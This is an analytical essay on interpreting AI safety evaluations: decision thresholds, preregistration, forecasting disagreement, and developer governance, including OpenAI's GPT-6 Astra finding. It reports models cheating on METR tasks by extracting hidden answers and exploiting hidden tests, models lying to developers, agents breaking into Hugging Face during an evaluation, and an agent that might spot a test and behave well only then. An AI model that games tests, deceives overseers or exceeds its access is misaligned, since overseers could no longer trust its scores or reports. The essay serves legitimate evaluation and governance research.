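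The tests may also have mattered less than they seem to. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next, most advanced model would have the new safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before they were required and to start improving them. A rule-out standard should lead developers to prepare early in this way. But because Anthropic had already planned to use the safeguards, the case is weaker evidence that a company will accept an unplanned restriction when a test goes badly.

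To give one verdict on each model, a rule written in advance would have needed a single limit for the planning trial with the margin included, a way to combine conflicting test results, and a way to handle models in the middle zone. Under a rule-out approach, the natural choice is to apply the safeguards to those models until further tests clear them. Sonnet 4 would then have launched with ASL-3 safeguards too.

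### How much doubt justifies a restriction

A developer can make two mistakes. It can restrict a safe model, at a cost c, or it can release a dangerous one, at a loss L. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, the expected cost of restricting it is (1 − p)c and the expected loss from releasing it is pL. It should restrict the model when the second is larger, which happens when

p > c / (c + L)

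Suppose that missing a danger is 50 times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, so c = 1 and L = 50. The cut-off is 1/51, or about 2 percent. Suppose also that before any test there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and that the available test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
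|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | about 31% |
| Clean | 20 | 720 | about 2.7% |

A clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10 percent to 2.7 percent, which is still above the cut-off. The developer should restrict the model whatever the test finds, so the test is no use for this decision. It would be just as useless under a rule-in standard that required danger to be more likely than not, because even a flagged model, with a 31 percent probability of danger, would not be restricted.

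A strict rule-out standard therefore needs a test that misses few dangerous models. If the false alarm rate stays at 20 percent, the test in the example would have to catch about 86 percent of dangerous models before a clean result could justify release. If a missed danger were 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, the test would have to catch more than 99 percent. A second clean result would help if the two tests failed for unrelated reasons. Often they don't, because the model may well hide its ability in both tests, or the testers may well prompt it badly in both.

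The starting probability matters as much as the test. With the original costs and the original test, someone who started at 5 percent would be at about 1.3 percent after a clean result and would release the model. The test changes the decision only for people who start between about 0.5 and 7.4 percent. Anyone below that range would release even a flagged model, and anyone above it would restrict even a clean one. Two people who agreed on the test, the cut-off and the costs could therefore still reach opposite verdicts if they started from different probabilities.

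The cut-off also depends on how burdensome the restriction is. Filters that block a narrow class of biological requests impose little burden, so a small probability of danger is enough to justify them. A pause in development is far more burdensome, so it is justified only by a higher probability of danger or a larger possible loss.

Turning a test result into a verdict gets harder as models improve, because the starting probability of danger rises and the tests provide weaker evidence of safety once models begin to pass them. METR designed a set of AI research tasks to take human experts eight hours. By early 2025, language models did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter concluded that it was becoming harder to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable. He also complained that in their reports, companies tend to drift into exploring what a model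 can do. To put an upper bound on its ability, companies would have to give it increasingly hard tasks until it failed.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Anthropic's planning trial left open whether novices with AI help could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the participants, 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude's Opus 4 series, without the usual safety filters.

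Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed them. Taken alone, this result suggests that AI did not help novices.

But nine successes are too few to show much. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed, but the work proved much harder. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

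Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 percent and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

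A company that wanted to release its model could cite the first result, and a critic could cite the last. Registering the main outcome prevented the researchers from choosing whichever comparison looked best. But the trial was still not a safety test, because they had designed it to detect help from the model, and failing to detect help does not rule it out.

To produce a verdict, the rule would have had to define the smallest uplift that counts as dangerous. If that were a tripling of success, the intervals for the main outcome and the pooled estimate would both exclude it, and the model would pass a rule-out standard. If it were a doubling, neither interval would exclude it, so the model would fail that standard. Neither interval would establish a doubling either, so under a rule-in standard the model would not be restricted. The rule would also have had to specify whether to use the main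 outcome or the individual tasks, whether to count people who dropped out, and what to do if the trial turned out too small.

It would also have needed a procedure for changes. After the trial, the researchers lowered the success cut-off for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had supplied limited materials. They didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have been favouring either one. A company that lowers a cut-off after seeing its own model's score could be choosing the cut-off to get the result it wants.

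Finally, the rule would have had to specify which users' success counts. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A more practised user might have got more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them will both improve.

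### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR had difficulty scoring a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The test used a suite of software tasks to find the model's 50 percent *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored such attempts:

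| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a stolen answer as a failure seems fair, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But this understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and finding the exploit is itself a sign of skill. Discarding the attempts avoids both crediting the model for a stolen answer and understating its ability, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

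The rule METR had set in advance gave a single figure of 11.3 hours, but METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The verdict is plausible, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under assessment. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

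A scoring rule was therefore not enough, because someone would also have had to specify how much cheating voids the test and what happens then. Under a rule-out standard, a void test would leave the restriction in place until other evidence lifted it, and the rule would have to list what evidence could do so. The rule would also need a limit in hours. If OpenAI had set the limit at 20 hours, METR's standard estimate would have been below it and the other two estimates above it. Even the standard estimate's interval would have included the limit, running from 5 to 40 hours.

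### Anthropic's retreat from fixed tests

In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models knew enough biology to pass the readily available tests, so those tests could not rule out a high risk, but the evidence was too weak to make a strong public case that there was one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but acknowledges that they may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under the new policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's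 report on the model, the company now puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

An overall assessment can include evidence that a fixed cut-off would ignore, such as the outside testers' impressions of Claude Opus 4. But it also lets the developer decide how much doubt to tolerate, and the developer has a stake in the result. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, relay an argument for the new policy that Anthropic had an incentive under the old one not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. The decision rule shows how much such an incentive could matter. A company bears most of the cost of restricting its own model, while a catastrophe would fall mainly on other people. If the company counted only a tenth of the loss in the earlier example, L would fall from 50 to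 5 and its cut-off would rise from about 2 percent to about 17 percent. It would then release the model after the clean result that left a 2.7 percent chance of danger.

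## Agreeing beforehand what a result would mean

Anthropic moved away from fixed cut-offs partly because its test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Another way to deal with ambiguous results is to pre-register their interpretation. For a single test, this takes five steps:

1. The people who disagree list every result the test could produce, including a spoiled test.
2. Each of them writes down what each result would show and how far it would move them. "I would be more worried" is too vague. "I would go from 5 percent to 30 percent" is specific enough.
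3. They fix the analysis, which means the number of runs, the scoring rules, the grounds for excluding an attempt and the statistical method.
4. They name an arbiter to rule on anything the plan fails to cover. Both sides have to trust this person before the result is in.
5. They publish the document with a date on it, and only then run the test.

Psychologists do much of this in *adversarial collaborations*, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) describes one on whether people's politics are related to how readily they change their beliefs given evidence. The collaborators tested three hypotheses in two studies with 6,181 people in total.

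Researchers much more often publish only their hypotheses and planned analysis, which is called *preregistration*. The researchers who ran the laboratory trial with novices did this but did not register how much help from AI would count as dangerous.

### The record in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have registered their trials for long enough to show what difference it makes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. None of those investigators had registered their outcomes before publishing. All the investigators who published from 2000 onwards had, and only 2 of their 25 trials (8 percent)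 showed a significant benefit.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been able to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of these trials might have looked like successes, which is close to the rate in the earlier trials.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one possibility, that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective older ones, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But fewer effective heart drugs may have been in development by the later period. Some of the later trials also began in the early 1990s, years before the public registry opened, so their investigators must have registered them partway through.

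Psychologists have tried a stricter version, the *Registered Report*, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may be due to researchers choosing Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, but it seems unlikely that psychologists ordinarily predict their results correctly 96 percent of the time.

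Preregistration without a journal's advance commitment to publish has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but the comparison gave no robust evidence that preregistration stops researchers from trying analyses until one works or inventing the hypothesis afterwards.

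One likely reason is that researchers depart from their plans and nobody makes them disclose it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one change that the researchers had not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants. Some changes were harmless. In one study, the researchers disclosed that they had mistakenly recruited one child more than the 80 they had planned to test.

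Claesen and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether researchers had kept to their plans. They left out 11 other plans because they could not identify the final version or it lacked basic details. In the rest, researchers often changed their terms between the plan and the paper, or had planned a regression without saying exactly which variables it would include. When in doubt, Claesen and colleagues assumed there had been no change, so they may have undercounted the changes. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), which covers 300 studies, also reports that plans often lack detail and that undisclosed changes are frequent.

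In medicine, the rules against such changes are firmer, but journals do not always enforce them. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires investigators to report every planned outcome and declare any change. Investigators in 58 of the trials still made undeclared changes, by leaving out planned outcomes, swapping main and secondary ones, or adding new ones.

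Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. The registry was useful because it let outsiders catch the changes, but the editors who could have corrected the record often chose not to.

An AI developer that publishes in advance how it will interpret a test result could run into the same problems. If it writes "significant uplift" without a number, nobody will be able to tell whether it followed its plan. Even if the plan is precise, someone outside the company has to compare it with the final report and be able to publish what they find.

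### When to stop a trial

Investigators also have to agree in advance on when to stop a trial. A trial can last for years, and it would be wrong to keep giving patients a drug that is clearly killing them, or to withhold one that is clearly saving lives. But the more often investigators check the data, the more likely they are to mistake chance for a real effect. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of showing an effect. With five evenly spaced tests at that level, the chance that at least one shows an effect rises to about 14 percent.

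Statisticians correct for this with a *stopping boundary*, which requires much stronger evidence early on. With five planned checks, a common version called the O'Brien–Fleming boundary has investigators stop at the first check only if a difference that large would arise by chance in about 1 in 200,000 trials of a useless drug. The threshold is about 1 in 120 at the third check and about 1 in 24 at the last. This keeps the chance of a false positive over the whole trial at 5 percent.

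An independent monitoring committee reviews the data as they accumulate, usually without the investigators seeing them, and recommends whether to continue the trial. Committees generally treat the boundary as guidance rather than an automatic rule, mainly because it covers a single outcome. The PREVENT trial, one of those that Kaplan and Irvin examined, tested a treatment to stop blood clots from recurring. It ended early because the treatment was working, but the deaths up to that point showed no significant benefit. A full follow-up might have shown one, and stopping early made it impossible to find out. A committee may also have seen new side effects, doubtful data from one hospital or the results of a similar trial. Results that cross the boundary early also tend to exaggerate the drug's effect, because chance has often helped them cross.

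The boundary is still useful when a committee departs from it. Anyone who wants to continue a trial past it has to give a reason unrelated to where the boundary is, and persuade people who don't work for the drug's manufacturer.

AI developers face a temptation to repeat a safety test until a model passes. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If a developer runs it five times on such a model and the errors are independent, the model has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once. An advance agreement therefore has to specify how many times the developer may run the test and how it will combine the results.

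### What people said would change their minds about AI

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked people on both sides of the argument about AI risk what observations would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week project, which had 22 participants. The 11 who were worried about AI were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The 11 sceptics were two subject experts and nine *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting events.

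The typical worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the typical sceptic spent 80. They read background material, debated online and talked in pairs on video calls. At the start, the median worried participant thought there was a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse almost as complete. The median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. Eight weeks later the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Some of the worried participants had lowered their estimates because governments were taking AI more seriously, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

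The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible observations, and the participants made forecasts about 33 of the most promising, nearly all to be settled by 2030. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the researchers worked out how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

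One question did best at bringing the two sides together. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". There were 121 ways to pair a worried participant with a sceptic, and for 49 of those pairs this question promised to remove more disagreement than any other. Rosenberg and colleagues give the figures for a pair in the middle of the range:

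| | Chance that testers find these abilities | Risk of catastrophe now | If testers find them | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Sceptic | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the gap should shrink to 21.48 points on average, a reduction of about 5 percent. (Their measure is logarithmic; a plain weighted average of the last two gaps is about 21.7.) The best question that 22 people could find in two months would therefore leave almost all of their disagreement in place. The gap shrinks only if testers find nothing. If they find the dangerous abilities, this pair will be further apart, because the worried participant will change their estimate much more than the sceptic will.

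A trigger can still work in that case, because people can agree on a restriction without agreeing on the risk. The median sceptic in the whole group would raise their estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if testers found these abilities. Suppose everyone thinks a catastrophe would be 500 times as bad as a restriction that prevents it. By the decision rule given earlier, they should support the restriction when the risk is above about 0.2 percent. The median worried participant would then support it whatever the testers find, while the median sceptic would support it only after a positive result. A negative result would bring their estimates slightly closer together but leave them disagreeing about what to do. Real restrictions reduce the risk without eliminating it, so the true cut-off would be higher, but the same pattern can hold. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60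 percent of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance.

Several popular topics of debate were useless for this purpose. The median person on each side said it would make no difference if the American economy grew by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the US government required AI systems to be tested before deployment. Many participants pointed out that the economy had grown that fast before without AI.

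The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate to 6 percent, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics cared more about what other superforecasters thought. This makes it hard to choose an arbiter, since a ruling from a panel that only one side respects could easily widen the disagreement.

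Participants also worried about wording. One question was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing goals such as self-preservation as a step towards other goals. A participant complained that the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". A sceptic pointed out that the answer on the METR criterion might be "Yes, but only barely". Some of the worried participants said that a positive METR finding would make them less worried, because it would show that testers were catching dangerous abilities in time. Asking beforehand showed that people on the same side would interpret the same result in opposite ways.

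The project was small, and most forecasts took about ten minutes. The organisers asked about observations one at a time, so nobody knows how far the sceptics would move if several alarming things happened together.

### Promises that nobody made

One argument for a pause relies on *retroactive if-then commitments*, which are commitments that people would have made if someone had asked them earlier. If AI researchers had written down in 2020 when development should stop, they might well have said that it should stop when a model deceives people or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or come close. On this argument, developers should act as if they had made that commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and those protections are in place.

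People can reasonably change their view of what a result means as they learn more. In 2020, it was natural to assume that a model that could deceive its developers would have lasting goals of its own and some ability to pursue them. But if a model will lie about deleting a file just to finish a task, a lie is weaker evidence of danger than people expected. Medical editors defended changes to trial outcomes in much the same way. A table of their responses in *COMPare* includes the remark that planned outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong". That is true, and the standard they had endorsed allows investigators to change outcomes as long as they declare the change.

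Neither side of this argument is bound by anything written before the evidence came in. Someone reconstructing the views of 2020 can choose from everything people might have said, and will tend to remember the warnings that came true. Such a choice could have made a large difference in the heart trials, where only 2 of the 25 registered trials succeeded on their main outcome but 12 succeeded on something else. One version of the argument even counts a milestone that a model narrowly missed, on the grounds that a near miss is almost as worrying. That may be a sensible precaution, but it changes the cut-off after the score is known. People who reply that the old criteria were poor have just as much freedom, because anyone can find fault with a criterion once a model has met it.

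The forecasts from 2023 are better evidence, because people wrote them down. The median worried participant gave a 65 percent chance that the four published examples of models pursuing goals such as self-preservation would appear, and said that these examples would not change their estimate of the risk. One participant explained that such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate". So in 2023 even some people who were very worried about AI did not regard laboratory demonstrations of bad behaviour as decisive, which is a reason to doubt that everyone would have named them as grounds for a pause in 2020.

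This doesn't show that the demonstrations are harmless. People's views change little when something they expected happens, and many of these participants probably already thought the risk was high enough to justify strong measures. Self-preservation also differs from deception.

Observers can sometimes tell whether someone who rejects an old criterion has learned something or is making excuses. A person who has learned something can usually explain what was wrong with the criterion without mentioning that a model has met it, and can offer a new one that a future model might meet. For example, someone who thinks a lie in an artificial test is weak evidence should be able to describe a lie that would be strong evidence. Transformer similarly argued that people who call for evidence-based regulation should, if they are serious, name concrete triggers for action. The retroactive argument cannot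 show that anyone has broken a promise, but it is a fair reason to ask sceptics what they would accept instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to let its coding agent change the company's software without human review. An outside critic thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the agent would deceive its overseers in this job within a year. The company's head of product thinks it is 5 percent. They agree that human review should stay if the chance is above 25 percent, which is the right cut-off if wrongly removing review would be three times as bad as keeping it needlessly.

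They design a test together. The agent gets 1,000 tasks in a copy of the company's software, where a safety monitor slows it down. Its instructions forbid it to touch the monitor, and after each task it has to report whether it did. It then does 1,000 matching tasks in which it may remove the monitor. It has no reason to lie about it in this second set, so any false denials there are presumably mistakes. The agent will probably remove the monitor more often when it is allowed to, which gives it more chances to make such mistakes, so the comparison slightly favours the company. Two scorers see the agent's reports and the changes to the code, but not the instructions.

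The critic and the head of product agree that deception is a serious problem if false denials are at least 1 percentage point more common when removing the monitor is forbidden. They also agree on two checks. The scorers will receive some reports from a model that engineers have trained to deceive, and they must catch 90 percent of its lies. The test is void if, in more than 5 percent of the runs, the agent's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test.

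Finally, they agree on how strong the evidence would be. They expect a bad result to be ten times as likely from an agent that would deceive people on the job as from one that would not. They expect a clean result to be 0.4 times as likely, and an unclear one to be equally likely from either. Multiplying each person's odds by these numbers gives their new estimates:

| Result | Example: false denials when forbidden and when allowed | Critic, starting at 40% | Head of product, starting at 5% |
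|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: the 95% confidence interval for the difference is entirely above 1 point | 30 and 5 | 87% | 34% |
| Clean: the interval is entirely below 1 point | 4 and 2 | 21% | 2% |
| Unclear: the interval includes 1 point, or a check fails | 12 and 2 | 40% | 5% |

After a bad result, the head of product can no longer say that the agent was only confused, because confusion should have produced about as many false denials when the agent had nothing to hide. The company also can't say that 30 lies in 1,000 tasks is too few to matter, or that the tasks were artificial, because it accepted the limit and helped write the tasks. The two people's estimates are now further apart than when they started, but both are above 25 percent, so human review stays.

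After a clean result, the critic cannot cite the four false denials and argue that even one lie is too many. Nor can the critic call the scorers careless if they caught the planted liar. Both people are now below 25 percent, so the company can remove the review.

If the result doesn't clearly show whether the agent passed or failed, the company and the critic will still disagree about human review, so they need a rule for this case. Under a rule-out standard, the review stays until a larger test clears the agent. They should agree on the size of that test now, or the company could repeat the small test until it got the result it wanted.

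A bad or a clean result brings the critic and the head of product to the same decision because the test is strong compared with their disagreement. The critic's odds of deception are about 13 times those of the head of product. Each person's odds after a bad result are 25 times what they would be after a clean one. If their starting odds had differed by a factor of more than 25, no cut-off would have let them agree both after a bad result and after a clean one. For the median participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the factor was more than 300 at the start. People who disagree that much need either a much stronger test or several good ones.

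### Disputes that remain

An agreement like this should end arguments about switched outcomes and moved cut-offs, because people would notice if the company later counted only lies that did damage or raised the limit from 1 point to 3. But as the medical journals showed, someone has to compare the final report with the plan and be free to publish any differences.

It is harder to tell whether the test was valid. An agent might recognise the test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, behave well for all 2,000 tasks and pass both checks. The planted liar shows that the scorers can catch the kinds of lies engineers know how to train into a model, but a more capable model might lie in ways nobody thought to include. The critic could have insisted on further checks, but only for problems someone had already thought of.

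People can also disagree about how far the result generalises. An agent that is honest about a monitor may be less honest about a missed deadline, after a week of continuous work, or once the company has trained it further. The two people agreed that a bad result was ten times as likely from an agent that would deceive people on the job as from one that wouldn't, but they had no data for that number, so it could be wrong. If the company records what its agents do in real use, it can check the number and correct it before the next test.

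An unforeseen problem can also defeat a plan that everyone has followed, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks.

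## What must happen when the trigger fires, and who decides

Once a developer accepts that a model has reached a threshold, the developer has to do what it promised. That may range from keeping better records to stopping work on the model. Someone also has to decide whether the developer has done enough, and people can disagree about that just as they can about a test result.

### From closer monitoring to a halt

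A developer can respond by logging what its models do inside the company and searching the logs for signs of trouble. It can block certain requests, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 with filters on biological questions. It can keep the model from the public, limit what its own staff use it for, delay the next training run or halt one under way.

Each response deals with a different danger, so a heavier response is not always more useful. Keeping a model from the public removes most of the danger that a criminal will get advice on weapons from it, as long as nobody steals the weights. It does little to prevent a model from speeding up AI research until people can no longer check the results, because the developer's own researchers are the ones using it. Sabotage by AI systems is also mainly an internal danger for now. Anthropic expects the risk to come mostly from systems in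 heavy use at AI companies, which could tamper with the training of later models and with the evidence about whether those models are safe.

| Response | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring inside the company | Sabotage by a model or an employee | Harm done before anyone reads the logs |
| Blocking some requests | Misuse by the public | Misuse by people who get round the filters or steal the weights |
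| Withholding release | Misuse by the public | Theft, misuse by insiders, and faster AI research |
| Waiting before using a new model in research | Research that speeds up before anyone has studied the model | Research that continues with older models |
| Delaying the next training run | A more capable model that arrives before the safeguards | Anything existing models can do |
| Halting training under way | New abilities, and harm a model does while in training | Anything existing models can do |

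A response also needs a specific condition for ending it. If a developer promises to pause until its safeguards are adequate, people will argue about what counts as adequate instead of whether the model is dangerous. Those who wanted to dismiss the test result will have the same reasons to approve the safeguards.

### What twelve companies had promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the written promises of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In its ideal framework, companies make if-then commitments with measurable limits for both the risk and the safeguards, and pause development or deployment if the safeguards fall short.

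Stelling and colleagues scored every framework on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions. Each of the 780 scores came with an explanation, a suggestion for improvement and, where one existed, a supporting quotation. The scores measure whether a company wrote a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring took judgement.

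Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have managed danger for decades. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised far more by using practices that already existed.

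The promises were especially loose about halting work. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its word without pausing. All twelve also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, and without such a limit nobody can tell when the safeguards have failed. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, and companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. Stelling and colleagues grant that this discretion may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain open.

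It was also unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and three other companies scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Uncertainty about AI is a weaker excuse for these gaps, since a company can create a risk officer role or an audit department modeled on a bank's without knowing what its next model will do.

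### Who makes the finding

The high score for governance reflects the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, which Anthropic has kept through later rewrites. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

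The same two people judge the risk and decide what to do, and one of them also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. Several arrangements limit their freedom. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. The Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Roughly once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

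Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The advisory group makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody warned them, but its members work for those executives, who can overrule them.

An outsider is more independent but usually has less power. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their findings but leaves the decision to its executives, so such a disagreement has no formal effect. It influences the company mainly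 through embarrassment, which works only if other people read the review and care about it.

Some people in the industry, including Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, worry that a regulator could have the power to enforce its findings. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei, who wants Congress to legislate, devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. His concern is fair, and it applies to anyone who makes that decision, including a chief executive judging his own company's product.

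### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to make such a judgement in the summer of 2026. Its April 2025 framework has two levels for cyber abilities, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also needs safeguards during development, because someone could steal it, or it could do damage itself, long before release. OpenAI had to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard.

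On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI thus restricted the model before knowing whether it had reached that level, as a rule-out standard requires. The restriction was narrower than a halt, because work that met the controls could continue. This was enough under the framework only if those controls met a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

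On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered the reinforcement learning meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment. OpenAI was also still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the end of that hold. The framework did not set a length for any pause, so OpenAI chose the two weeks itself.

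OpenAI formally declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations on 3 September. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if it has adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had had almost four weeks since its first warning to prepare them. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. The formal finding therefore affected who could use the model and for what. OpenAI had let its largest run go ahead four days before the finding, so nothing in the order of events suggests that the finding itself stopped any training.

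OpenAI had another reason for caution that summer besides the threshold. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. The controls on internal Astra work and the limits on Astra's cyber abilities follow naturally from the Critical threshold, and OpenAI would have needed something like them even without the attack.

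The two-week pause looks more like a response to the attack. It covered the company's latest models in general, not just the one that might be Critical, and Axios reported it under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But the two causes are hard to separate completely, because an agent breaking into a real company during a test is also evidence of how capable such agents are. The attack may well have made it harder to rule out the Critical level.

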